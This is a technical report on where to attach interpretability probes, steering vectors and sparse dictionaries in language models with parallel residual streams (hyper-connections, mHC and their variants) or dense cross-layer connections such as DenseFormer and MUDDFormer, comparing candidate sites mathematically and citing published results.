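# Where to attach probes, steering vectors and sparse dictionaries in models without a single residual stream

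## What probes, steering vectors and dictionaries assume about a transformer's layers

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse dictionaries are used to read or change a neural network's internal state while it runs. Interpretability researchers use probes to detect, for example, whether a language model represents a statement as false, steering vectors to make it more or less sycophantic, and dictionaries to break its activations into parts that a person can name. Each tool attaches to a vector of numbers in the model. Researchers used to be able to specify that vector with little more than a layer number, because the tools were developed alongside the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, in which a single vector per token carries the computation from layer to layer. "The activation at layer 20" is ambiguous in some recent models, which carry several such vectors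 side by side (hyper-connections are the main example) or give a layer direct access to the outputs of many earlier layers.

### One vector per token

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. In a model with seven billion parameters, $d$ is typically a few thousand. The model then changes these vectors in many small steps, one per sublayer. An attention sublayer brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. A feed-forward sublayer takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One attention sublayer and one feed-forward sublayer make up what people usually call a layer.

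Write $x_l$ for a token's vector before sublayer $l$, and $F_l$ for whatever that sublayer computes. The update is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

For attention, $F_l$ also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation omits. The "skip path" carries the old vector forward unchanged, and the sublayer only adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Unrolling the updates gives $x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l<L} F_l(x_l)$. At the end, the model rescales $x_L$ and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

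A site is an exact place in this computation where one can read or change an activation. In an ordinary transormer, one can specify a site by giving a layer, a place within that layer and a token. The places within a layer are the input and output of each sublayer, and the residual stream before and after each addition. "The activation at layer 20" conventionally means the layer output, which is the stream just after the twentieth layer's final addition.

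### The three tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. Training on labelled examples finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, predicts an example's label from its activation $x$. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, trained a probe to tell true from false statements of the form "this object is a group", leaving all statements about the structure under test out of the training data. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a true statement above a false one about 98% of the time, while a probe on word counts did no better than chance. Such a result shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the model uses it.

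A steering vector is a direction that one adds to activations, or removes from them, to change behaviour. The usual recipe takes the difference of means between examples that exhibit the behaviour and matched examples that do not:

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Steering by addition replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where the strength $\alpha$ is positive to promote the behaviour and negative to suppress it. Steering by projection removes the component of $x$ along $v$, replacing $x$ with $x - (\hat v \cdot x)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v = v/\lVert v \rVert$. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while projection moves each one by the size of its own component along $v$. This may be why Gangloff found that zeroing the component suppressed a concept more cleanly than subtracting its vector.

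The sparse autoencoder, the standard form of sparse dictionary, needs no labels. It computes $m$ feature activations from $x$, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$ while holding the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to a fixed length. The $\lambda$-weighted penalty pushes most features to zero on each token, so a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ account for each activation. Crosscoders extend the idea to several sites at once, and transcoders use it to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input.

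### Four properties of the layer output

These formulas don't require the layer output, and a probe can be trained on any vector in the network. The layer output became the usual place to attach these tools because it has four convenient properties. It is complete, because everything later layers receive about this token position from earlier depths passes through it (information from other positions arrives by attention). Every write is added to it with weight one. Its coordinates are comparable across depth. A vector added to it persists on the skip path.

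Completeness is the best supported of these assumptions. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the residual vectors of all positions at any one depth determine the output of a standard transformer. They also transplanted residual vectors between runs in six models of up to four billion parameters, and the output distributions matched exactly at every layer. The update equation made this result almost certain, but the check confirms that no side channel exists. Even the cache of keys and values that speeds up text generation contains only information that can be recomputed from the stream.

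The condition "all positions" matters because a single token's vector is a complete record only of what earlier layers did at that token. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with scrambled demonstrations and replaced the last token's vector with the one from a correct prompt. Doing this at one layer produced under 2% of the gain from doing it at that layer and every later one. The earlier tokens still held scrambled content, which attention kept bringing in. The same limit applies to reading information from a single token. Gangloff's concept vectors separated texts by topic with a score of about 0.75 (0.5 is chance) from the last token alone and about 0.96 from the average over all tokens, though much of that advantage came from plain vocabulary.

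Weight one means that each sublayer's output is added to the stream unscaled. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses this to split the logits into one term per module, writing them as the unembedding of a rescaled plain sum of embedding, attention and feed-forward outputs. For steering, it means that adding a fixed vector to a sublayer's output is equivalent to adding it to the stream just afterwards. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that the two differ once the added vector depends on the activation, since a correction computed from the sublayer's output alone doesn't account for what the skip path carries. They also differ in models that normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream.

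Rescaling makes the weight of one only approximate. Most current models normalise the stream before each sublayer reads it, dividing by the root mean square of its entries, so the sublayer receives the stream's direction but almost no information about its length. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside because, up to a variable scaling, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. But that scaling varies a good deal with depth because the stream tends to grow. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain that a write makes the stream longer if it is orthogonal to the stream or positively aligned with it, and that consistently opposed writes are unlikely in high dimensions. If the stream starts at length 1 and every write has length 1 and is orthogonal to the stream, the first write turns the stream by 45 degrees. Before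 the hundredth write the stream has length 10, and that write turns it by less than 6 degrees. Later sublayers could compensate with larger outputs, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages that. A write's effective weight therefore falls with depth, even though its nominal weight is always one. The stream's growth is also one reason for changing the architecture, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists hyper-connections among the remedies.

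The third property, comparable coordinates, also follows from the skip path. Because the path is an identity map, coordinate 17 at layer 10 is the same slot as coordinate 17 at layer 30, and one can multiply an early sublayer's output matrix by a late one's input matrix to see how strongly the two sublayers connect. All depths share one set of axes, but the choice of axes is arbitrary in theory, since rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In trained models, individual coordinates do carry special significance. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser.

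What they do not share is the direction of a given concept. The update equation shows how that can happen on an identity path. If $v_l$ is the difference-of-means vector before sublayer $l$, then

$$v_{l+1} = v_l + \big(\text{mean of } F_l \text{ on positive examples} - \text{mean of } F_l \text{ on negative examples}\big),$$

so every sublayer that responds differently to the two sets of examples can turn the vector. The measured turning is large. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and at the end of the stretch of layers where it takes shape. The mean cosine was 0.285, where 1 would mean no change and estimation noise alone would give about 0.97. Gangloff found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers, and vectors built from random groups of texts drifted just as fast. Much of that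 drift is common to all concepts: a single linear map, fitted on three quarters of them, predicted where the rest would point four layers later with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91, against 0.58 to 0.79 for assuming no movement. (The same texts served at every layer, which may flatter the fit.) *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) likewise reports that the frame rotates while the relations between directions hold.

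The turning can be abrupt. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), persona directions turned slowly through the early layers, turned sharply when one attention sublayer wrote its output (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), and then stayed fixed. A probe trained at one layer may therefore transfer well to a layer ten steps away or hardly at all, depending on how much the direction turns between them.

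As for persistence, suppose one adds a vector $\delta$ to $x_l$. The next state is then

$$x'_{l+1} = x_{l+1} + \delta + \big[F_l(x_l + \delta) - F_l(x_l)\big].$$

The skip path carries $\delta$ forward unchanged, and the bracketed term is the sublayer's response to it. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists "unless another layer actively deletes it", and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read. Shih and colleagues tested how far through the layers a model keeps depending on $\delta$ itself. They added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later layer, which left the accumulated responses in place. In all 14 cases, those responses alone did not sustain the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late, from around layer 22 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 18 or later in Llama-3.1-8B.

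Although an added vector $\delta$ persists through later layers, the choice of injection site still matters. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors separately for different layers. These vectors performed similarly, but the shift that an early vector produced in later layers was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for those layers. The added vector $\delta$ also keeps its length while the residual stream grows, so it tends to make up a smaller share of each successive sublayer's input.

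### The search for a layer

Even when all four properties roughly hold, researchers still have to choose a layer, and they have no theory for doing so. The standard method is a sweep, in which they build a steering vector at every candidate layer, test each vector at several strengths and keep the best combination. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) reports a sweep on three models of eight to nine billion parameters and five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. Testing 22 layers at five strengths took 110 steered runs per behaviour for each model, and the sweep has to be repeated for each new behaviour or model because the best layer often changes.

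The paper proposes a shortcut that ranks layers by how cleanly the training activations separate along the steering vector, relative to their spread. This requires no extra runs. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83% of the improvement that the full sweep found, and trying the top three recovered 97%. For some behaviours, the shortcut fell well short of the full sweep. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, trying the top three layers raised the rate of behaviour-matching answers from 0.32 to 0.76, while the full sweep reached 0.96. Small gaps mean little with 50 test questions per behaviour, but a gap of 0.20 is not small.

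How strongly to steer is no more settled than which layer to steer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice of strength "largely heuristic". The natural size of activations is a poor guide. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the change in activations between a scrambled and a correct prompt, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to that length. Depth and strength also interact. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) found that steering worked best at layers 10 to 16 and needed lower strengths in later layers. However, they measured strength in multiples of each layer's own vector, so a lower strength does not necessarily mean that a shorter vector was added.

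Sometimes no layer is clearly the best. When Gangloff recomputed which layer of a 64-layer model best separates concepts, using random halves of the texts, the result was layer 24 ten times and layer 60 twenty times, because the scores in between were almost flat. Methods that locate stored facts can also give varying results. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 of the same model, depending on how they worded the prompt.

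So even an ordinary transformer has no canonical layer in the weak sense that each depth has one obvious vector, but it is unclear which depth to use. A sweep over depths answers this but takes extra compute. In the strong sense, it is unclear which vector to use even at a fixed depth, say layer 20. A model with parallel streams has several candidates there, plus their average and the mixture that the next sublayer actually receives. A model whose layers draw directly on many earlier outputs may have no single complete vector there. From here on, this report deals with the strong sense, which a larger sweep does not resolve. Repeating the search of Hundia and colleagues for each stream of a four-stream model would take 440 runs per behaviour instead of 110, and it would still not test any combination of streams.

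## How parallel residual streams change the available sites

Hyper-connections (HC), introduced in *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), replace the residual stream with $n$ parallel vectors per token. Learned weights determine how each sublayer reads from these vectors and writes to them. The attention and feed-forward sublayers keep their usual width $d$, so the extra vectors add little computation. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model with four streams converged 1.8 times as fast as the same model with one.

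### One update, step by step

Write the $n$ streams of one token as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X_l$. Sublayer $l$ turns it into

$$X_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,X_l + h_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F_l(h_{\text{pre}}\,X_l).$$

The read map $h_{\text{pre}}$ and the write map $h_{\text{post}}$ are rows of $n$ numbers, and the residual mixer $H_{\text{res}}$ is an $n \times n$ matrix. Each sublayer has its own three. Before the first sublayer, the model copies the token's embedding into all $n$ streams. Every sublayer then goes through four steps:

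1. Read. The model adds up the streams, weighting stream $i$ by entry $i$ of $h_{\text{pre}}$. The result, $u_l = h_{\text{pre}} X_l$, is a single vector of $d$ numbers, the sublayer input.
2. Compute. The sublayer normalises $u_l$ and applies attention or the feed-forward network. This gives the sublayer output, $o_l = F_l(u_l)$, again a single vector.
3. Mix. On the skip path, a weighted combination of all the old streams replaces stream $i$, with the weights in row $i$ of $H_{\text{res}}$.
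4. Write. The model adds $o_l$ to every stream, multiplied for stream $i$ by entry $i$ of $h_{\text{post}}$.

After the last sublayer, the streams must be combined into one vector. Zhu and colleagues sum them, and because normalisation follows, the logits depend only on the average of the final streams. DeepSeek-V4, the best-known model with parallel streams, instead has a learned head that weights its four streams, as Sebastian Raschka describes in his guide to the architecture. With this head, differences between the final streams can also affect the logits.

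Every stream receives the same vector $o_l$, scaled by that stream's write weight. Zhu and colleagues initialize every write weight to 1 and every mixer to the identity matrix, and each sublayer initially reads from just one stream. The streams therefore start as exact copies of each other, and the untrained model computes the same function as an ordinary transformer. The streams begin to differ only once training makes the write weights unequal or changes the mixers.

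### Why the mixer needs a constraint

Each write passes through the mixer of every later sublayer, so it reaches the end of the model multiplied by a long product of matrices. If each mixer lengthened every signal by 10%, a signal would grow by a factor of about 3,600 over 86 sublayers, the number in the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model.

Zhu and colleagues saw no loss spikes in their one-billion-parameter experiments, but when Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections at DeepSeek, its loss surged around step 12,000. The amplification, measured as the largest absolute row or column sum of the product of the mixers, peaked near 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary skip path.

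Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires $H_{\text{res}}$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. The row condition makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones. The column condition makes the model divide all of each old stream among the new ones. Such a matrix cannot increase the overall length of $X_l$. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this guarantee holds over any number of sublayers.

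If two streams hold 4 and 0 in some coordinate, one step of a mixing matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere changes them to 3.6 and 0.4. Their average is still 2, but their difference has shrunk from 4 to 3.2. After ten steps without new writes, the difference would be 0.43.

The model produces a doubly stochastic matrix with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. It exponentiates $n^2$ unconstrained numbers to make them positive, then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. Dividing the rows slightly changes the column sums, so the procedure converges only in the limit. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds. Each round in their equations ends with the rows, so the rows sum to one up to rounding, but the columns do so only approximately. This error accumulates over depth. When mixers in the 27-billion-parameter mHC model were multiplied together, the largest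 row or column sum was about 1.6, which is far below 3,000 but still above 1.

### Weights computed from the token's own state

The three maps vary from token to token. For each token and sublayer, mHC flattens $X_l$ into a vector of $nd$ numbers, normalises it to $\hat x$ and computes

$$h_{\text{pre}} = \sigma(\alpha_{\text{pre}}\,\hat x\,\varphi_{\text{pre}} + b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad h_{\text{post}} = 2\sigma(\alpha_{\text{post}}\,\hat x\,\varphi_{\text{post}} + b_{\text{post}}),$$
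$$H_{\text{res}} = \mathrm{SK}\big(\alpha_{\text{res}}\,\mathrm{mat}(\hat x\,\varphi_{\text{res}}) + b_{\text{res}}\big).$$

The matrices $\varphi$, the biases $b$ and the scalars $\alpha$ are learned, $\mathrm{mat}$ arranges $n^2$ numbers into an $n \times n$ matrix, and $\mathrm{SK}$ is the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure. Read weights lie between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2. The formulas don't use the streams of other tokens. Because the sublayer normalises its input, only the proportions among the read weights affect what it computes.

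In the original design, the input-dependent part of a stream's read and write weights comes from that stream alone. In mHC it comes from all the streams, so an intervention on one stream can change the weights of all of them. The choice has little effect on model quality. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, compared the two options in 15-billion-parameter models with the mixer fixed to the identity. Restricting either the read or the write weights to their own stream raised the loss by 0.001 to 0.003.

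An intervention on a stream therefore changes both the content that later sublayers receive and the weights with which the model reads, writes and mixes streams. Routing is live if these weights can respond to the intervention, and frozen if the experimenter holds them at their values from the unmodified run. With frozen routing, the pathway outside the sublayers $F_l$ is linear in $X_l$. This makes it much easier to analyse, but it is no longer exactly the model's own computation.

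### The stream mean

One quantity in an mHC model behaves much like the old residual stream. Let $m_l = \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top X_l$ be the average of the $n$ streams, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. Averaging both sides of the update gives

$$m_{l+1} = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top H_{\text{res}} X_l + \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top h_{\text{post}}^\top F_l(h_{\text{pre}} X_l).$$

The columns of $H_{\text{res}}$ sum to one, so $\mathbf{1}^\top H_{\text{res}} = \mathbf{1}^\top$ and the first term is just $m_l$. Hence

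$$m_{l+1} = m_l + \bar h_l\,F_l(h_{\text{pre}} X_l), \qquad \bar h_l = \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i h_{\text{post},i}.$$

Mixing the streams never changes their mean. The mean is a running sum that starts from the embedding $x_0$, $m_L = x_0 + \sum_{l<L} \bar h_l\, o_l$, as in an ordinary transformer, except that each sublayer output $o_l$ is multiplied by a token-dependent weight $\bar h_l$ between 0 and 2. The equation also holds under live routing, but an intervention may then change $\bar h_l$.

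This identity is exact only if the mixer is exactly doubly stochastic. If column $j$ sums to $c_j$ instead of 1, mixing shifts the mean by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (c_j - 1)\,x_{l,j}$. If every row still sums to exactly 1, the deviations $c_j - 1$ add up to zero, so any component shared by all streams cancels and only the differences between streams shift the mean. The shift from one sublayer is small. But if the product of the mixers over many sublayers had a column sum of 1.6, one early stream would count for 60% more in a later mean than it should, so anyone relying on the identity across many sublayers should check it on their model.

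The mean is still not a complete state. Split the streams into $X_l = \mathbf{1}m_l + \tilde X_l$, where $\tilde X_l$ holds each stream's deviation from the mean. The sublayer input is then

$$u_l = \Big(\textstyle\sum_i h_{\text{pre},i}\Big)\,m_l + h_{\text{pre}}\tilde X_l,$$

and the second term vanishes only if the read weights are equal or the deviations happen to cancel. Two streams holding 4 and 0 have the same mean as two holding 2 and 2, but read weights of 0.9 and 0.1 turn the first pair into 3.6 and the second into 2.0. The deviations also help to determine the routing weights themselves.

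The mean leaves out more when the streams differ more. In *oHC*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same split to prove that doubly stochastic mixing can shorten the state only by shrinking the streams' deviations from the mean, and the streams in their small mHC model did become more alike. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash stay distinct, with an average cosine of about 0.40 between them. For four streams of equal length, that would leave about 45% of the total squared length in the deviations.

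### Why "stream 2" has no fixed meaning

Nothing in the update depends on the order of the streams. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of whatever it multiplies. Build a second model with the maps $h_{\text{pre}}P^\top$, $h_{\text{post}}P^\top$ and $P H_{\text{res}} P^\top$, and suppose that its streams before sublayer $l$ are $P X_l$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix, its next state is

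$$P H_{\text{res}} P^\top P X_l + P h_{\text{post}}^\top F_l(h_{\text{pre}} P^\top P X_l) = P X_{l+1}.$$

Every sublayer receives the same input as before, and the streams come out in a different order. The starting condition holds because all streams begin as copies of one embedding. Normalisation, the sigmoid and Sinkhorn-Knopp treat all streams alike, so reordering the entries of $\varphi$ and $b$ to match $P$ reorders the computed weights. If the final head's weights follow the same order, the two models compute identical outputs.

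A model with four streams thus has 24 equivalent numberings, and training is no more likely to arrive at one than another unless the initialisation favours it. Runs that use Zhu and colleagues' initialisation, in which successive sublayers read from successive streams, might end up with similar numberings. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so comparing runs stream by stream requires matching the streams first.

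With a learned mixer, the stream numbering is arbitrary at each layer, even within one model. Renumbering the streams with a different permutation $P_l$ at every depth changes the mixer from $H_{\text{res}}$ to $P_{l+1} H_{\text{res}} P_l^\top$, which is still doubly stochastic. "Stream 2" at layer 10 and "stream 2" at layer 30 are therefore the same stream only to the extent that the mixers between them are close to the identity.

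### Variants and the models that use them

Several large models now have parallel streams. Those in the table each have four and are mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their parameters for each token. The sizes come from DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Motif Technologies' report *Motif 3* (2026), Tencent's model card *Hy4 Preview* and the Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

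| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Residual pathway | Streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | mHC | 4 of width 4,096 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | mHC | 4 of width 7,168 |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion (13.2 billion) | mHC with smaller write weights | 4 of width 4,096 |
| Hy4-preview | 770 billion (49 billion) | identity hyper-connections | 4 of width 6,144 |
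| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion (6 billion), plus 51 billion in embedding tables | gated residual | 4 |

Motif 3 stays closest to the original mHC. During training, write weights above 1 repeatedly amplified sublayer outputs until very large activations built up. Motif Technologies therefore lowered the factor in front of the sigmoid from 2 to 1 as training went on, so $\bar h_l$ is always below 1 in the finished model.

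Hy4-preview drops mixing altogether and sets $H_{\text{res}}$ to the identity. Each stream is then a plain running sum of sublayer outputs, with its own weights. The mean identity holds without any Sinkhorn-Knopp error, and a stream keeps its number from the first layer to the last. Zhang and colleagues also show that one can expand the input of sublayer $j$ exactly, starting from any earlier sublayer $L$:

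$$u_j = h_{\text{pre},j}\,X_L + \sum_{k=L}^{j-1} \big(h_{\text{pre},j} \cdot h_{\text{post},k}\big)\,o_k,$$

where the second subscript now names the sublayer. The dot product replaces the weight of one that every write has in an ordinary transformer. If sublayer $k$ writes mostly to stream 1 and sublayer $j$ reads mostly from stream 3, it is close to zero, and $j$ receives almost nothing directly from $k$. In mHC, the product of the mixers between the two sublayers goes between the read and write maps.

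Removing the mixer seems to hurt performance little. Zhang and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models averaged 55.4 points on five benchmarks with identity mixing, 55.0 with mHC and 52.4 with an ordinary residual stream. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them. When they trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the usual learning rate, mHC had very large gradient spikes while identity mixing remained stable. Unconstrained mixing scored highest, at 56.2, but it brings back the risk of amplification.

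Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose release LMSYS (2026) reported in August, also has no mixer in its gated residual. As Raschka explains in *gated residuals*, a read module compresses the four streams into one sublayer input, and a write module adds the output back with one learned gate per stream. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the read module includes normalisation, which replaces the sublayer's own. A tool attached to the sublayer input here therefore receives a normalised vector, whereas in DeepSeek-V4 normalisation comes after the read.

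Guo and colleagues propose orthogonal hyper-connections, which make the mixer a rotation. The rotation preserves the overall length of $X_l$, but it can have negative entries and can move content between the mean and the deviations, so the mean is no longer a running sum. In their tests on models of 3.9 billion parameters, this design predicted benchmark answers best, at 1.053 bits per byte (lower is better), against 1.072 for identity mixing, 1.080 for mHC and 1.092 for an ordinary residual stream. Repeating a run with another random seed suggested a standard deviation of 0.006, so the lead is clear at this model size. If it holds at larger sizes, developers would have a reason to adopt the variant in which the stream mean is least useful as a site.

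*xHC* (2026) expands the residual pathway to 16 streams in models of 18 and 28 billion parameters. Every sublayer reads all 16 streams but mixes and writes to only four. Two of the four are fixed and a router picks the other two for each token, so the other 12 streams remain unchanged for that token. The mixer for the four active streams is doubly stochastic, so mixing still preserves the mean of all 16. After a feed-forward sublayer, the model combines the output with filtered versions that also draw on up to eleven earlier tokens, so the vector written to a stream is no longer a multiple of the sublayer output. Changing that output at one token also changes what the model writes at later tokens.

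As Zhu and colleagues describe it, AltUp, the design used in Google's Gemma 3n, also widens the residual state but passes only part of it through the sublayers. A sublayer's input therefore represents the part in use and can miss information held in the rest. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison at one billion parameters, AltUp ended with a slightly higher loss than the ordinary baseline, while hyper-connections ended with a lower one.

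Some recent designs also change when the model computes its read and write weights. According to Raschka, each sublayer in DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which has four streams of 5,120 entries, reads with weights that the preceding sublayer computed. SimpleHC, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, computes the read and write weights for four sublayers at once from the streams at the start of the group. In both cases, the streams at a given depth do not fully determine the rest of the computation, because later sublayers also use weights computed earlier. Someone who transplants the streams from one run into another has to transplant those weights too. SimpleHC also never stores the intermediate streams within a group, so a tool would have to reconstruct them from the write weights and sublayer outputs.

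### Five candidate sites

In an ordinary transformer, the running vector before a sublayer is at once the only stream, the complete state, the average of all streams and the sublayer's input before normalisation. With $n$ streams these become four different things. Adding the sublayer output, which was always separate, gives five candidate sites at each depth:

- One stream, $x_{l,i}$, a vector of $d$ numbers.
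- All streams stacked, $X_l$ flattened into $nd$ numbers. That is 16,384 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 28,672 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.
- The stream mean, $m_l$. No sublayer receives it as such, so it has to be calculated from the streams.
- The sublayer input, $u_l = h_{\text{pre}}X_l$.
- The sublayer output, $o_l = F_l(u_l)$.

The table compares them on the four convenient properties of the ordinary layer output. It assumes exact mHC, with weights recomputed at each sublayer. The entries follow from the equations above, not from experiments.

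| Site | Complete | Writes arrive with weight one | Coordinates comparable across depth | Added vector persists on the skip path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One stream | No | No, weight $h_{\text{post},i}$ | Yes, but the stream's identity can blur | Not in place: mixing spreads it over other streams |
| All streams stacked | Yes | No, a different weight in each stream | Yes, with the same reservation | Its mean does, its deviations can shrink |
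| Stream mean | No | No, weight $\bar h_l$ | Yes | Yes |
| Sublayer input | Only for that sublayer's own input | No, the weight depends on the read, write and mixing maps | Yes, but the blend of streams changes each time | No |
| Sublayer output | No | It is the write itself, before scaling | Yes | Yes, in the mean, after scaling by $\bar h_l$ |

Of the single residual stream's useful properties, parallel streams best preserve comparable coordinates. The three maps combine whole streams and never mix one coordinate with another, so coordinate 17 of any stream feeds only coordinate 17 of later streams along the skip path. The $d$-dimensional sites therefore all share one set of axes, and a direction found at one site can be tried at another. As in an ordinary transformer, a concept may not keep the same direction across sites.

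Only the full stack of streams is now complete, and as before, completeness requires the streams of all tokens. The sublayer input $u_l$ is closest to what the model uses at a given moment, because it is all that an attention or feed-forward block receives from the token's streams. However, the skip path branches off before the sublayer reads the streams, so a change to $u_l$ reaches later layers only through that sublayer's output. The same change to the streams also reaches later layers through the skip path.

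Under identity mixing, a vector added to one stream stays there in full, as does anything added to the whole stack, and a stream number refers to the same stream at every layer of a model. But a single stream still holds only part of the residual state, and layers still write to the streams with weights that vary by token. In Hy4-preview, each stream can therefore be followed from layer to layer, but "the activation at layer 20" is still ambiguous.

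## How dense cross-layer connections change the available sites

Hyper-connections widen the running state, but each sublayer still reads only that state. Dense cross-layer connections let a layer draw directly on the outputs of many earlier layers. Write $v_0$ for a token's embedding and $v_i$ for the output of sublayer $i$, counting from 1. These vectors are the sources, and a sublayer that takes them in is a reader. The input to reader $l$ is a weighted sum:

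$$u_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} a_{i,l}\,v_i.$$

In an ordinary transformer every $a_{i,l}$ is 1, so a write reaches all later sublayers equally. With dense connections the weight depends on the sublayer reading the write, so the same write can reach one sublayer with weight 0.7 and another with 0.01.

Parallel streams also give each pair of sublayers its own weight, but with less freedom, because everything that crosses a given depth has to pass through the $n$ streams. For any one token, the table of weights from sublayers before that depth to those after it therefore has rank at most $n$. The Kimi team at Moonshot AI uses this kind of rank to compare designs in *Attention Residuals* (2026). The full version of the team's own design has no such limit.

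### Fixed weights: DenseFormer

Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, added an averaging step after each transformer layer. The weights are learned numbers that stay the same for every token. If $y_0$ is the embedding and $y_i$ the output of layer $i$, then layer $l$ receives

$$u_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} a_{i,l}\,y_i, \qquad y_i = u_i + w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is everything that the attention and feed-forward sublayers of layer $i$ add. Each layer keeps its ordinary skip path inside, so the sources here are whole states, and they overlap: $y_3$ contains a share of $y_2$, which contains a share of $y_1$. The weight with which a write $w_k$ reaches layer $l$ therefore has to count every route:

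$$c_{k,l} = a_{k,l} + \sum_{i=k+1}^{l-1} a_{i,l}\,c_{k,i}.$$

Suppose layer 3 puts weight 0 on $y_1$ and weight 1 on $y_2$, while layer 2 puts weight 1 on $y_1$. Then $c_{1,3} = 0 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$, so layer 3 receives the first layer's write in full despite its zero weight on $y_1$. Finding which layers ignore a write therefore requires computing $c$ rather than reading $a$ from the checkpoint.

DenseFormer's cross-layer weights are fixed, which is a big advantage for interpretability because an intervention can't change them. Recomputing the weights after an intervention (live routing) therefore gives the same result as holding them at their original values (frozen routing).

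Later papers mostly use DenseFormer as a baseline, with mixed results. In *MUDDFormer*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that fixed dense weights lowered the perplexity of a 405-million-parameter model from 11.68 to 11.44 (lower is better). The Kimi team found no gain, with a loss of 1.767 against 1.766 for the ordinary model. Both groups got better results with weights that vary by token.

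### Separate mixtures for queries, keys and values: MUDDFormer

An attention sublayer uses its input in three ways. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and values are what it copies from them. In an ordinary transformer all three come from the same vector, which also continues along the skip path. MUDDFormer gives each of the four uses its own mixture. For $s \in \{Q, K, V, R\}$, where $R$ is the residual (the skip path), layer $l$ receives

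$$u_l^{s} = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} a_{i,l}^{s}\,y_i, \qquad a_{\cdot,l}^{s} = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y_{l-1})\,W_1^{s}\big)W_2^{s} + b_l^{s}.$$

The matrices and the bias $b_l^s$ are learned, and GELU is a nonlinear function. The layer adds the attention output to $u_l^R$, and the feed-forward sublayer reads that sum. At the start of training, all the weight is on the latest layer, so the model is an ordinary transformer.

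Layer $l$ computes its mixing weights from only the latest source, $y_{l-1}$. A change to an older source affects these weights only if it also alters $y_{l-1}$, while a change to $y_{l-1}$ can shift the weights of all four mixtures at once.

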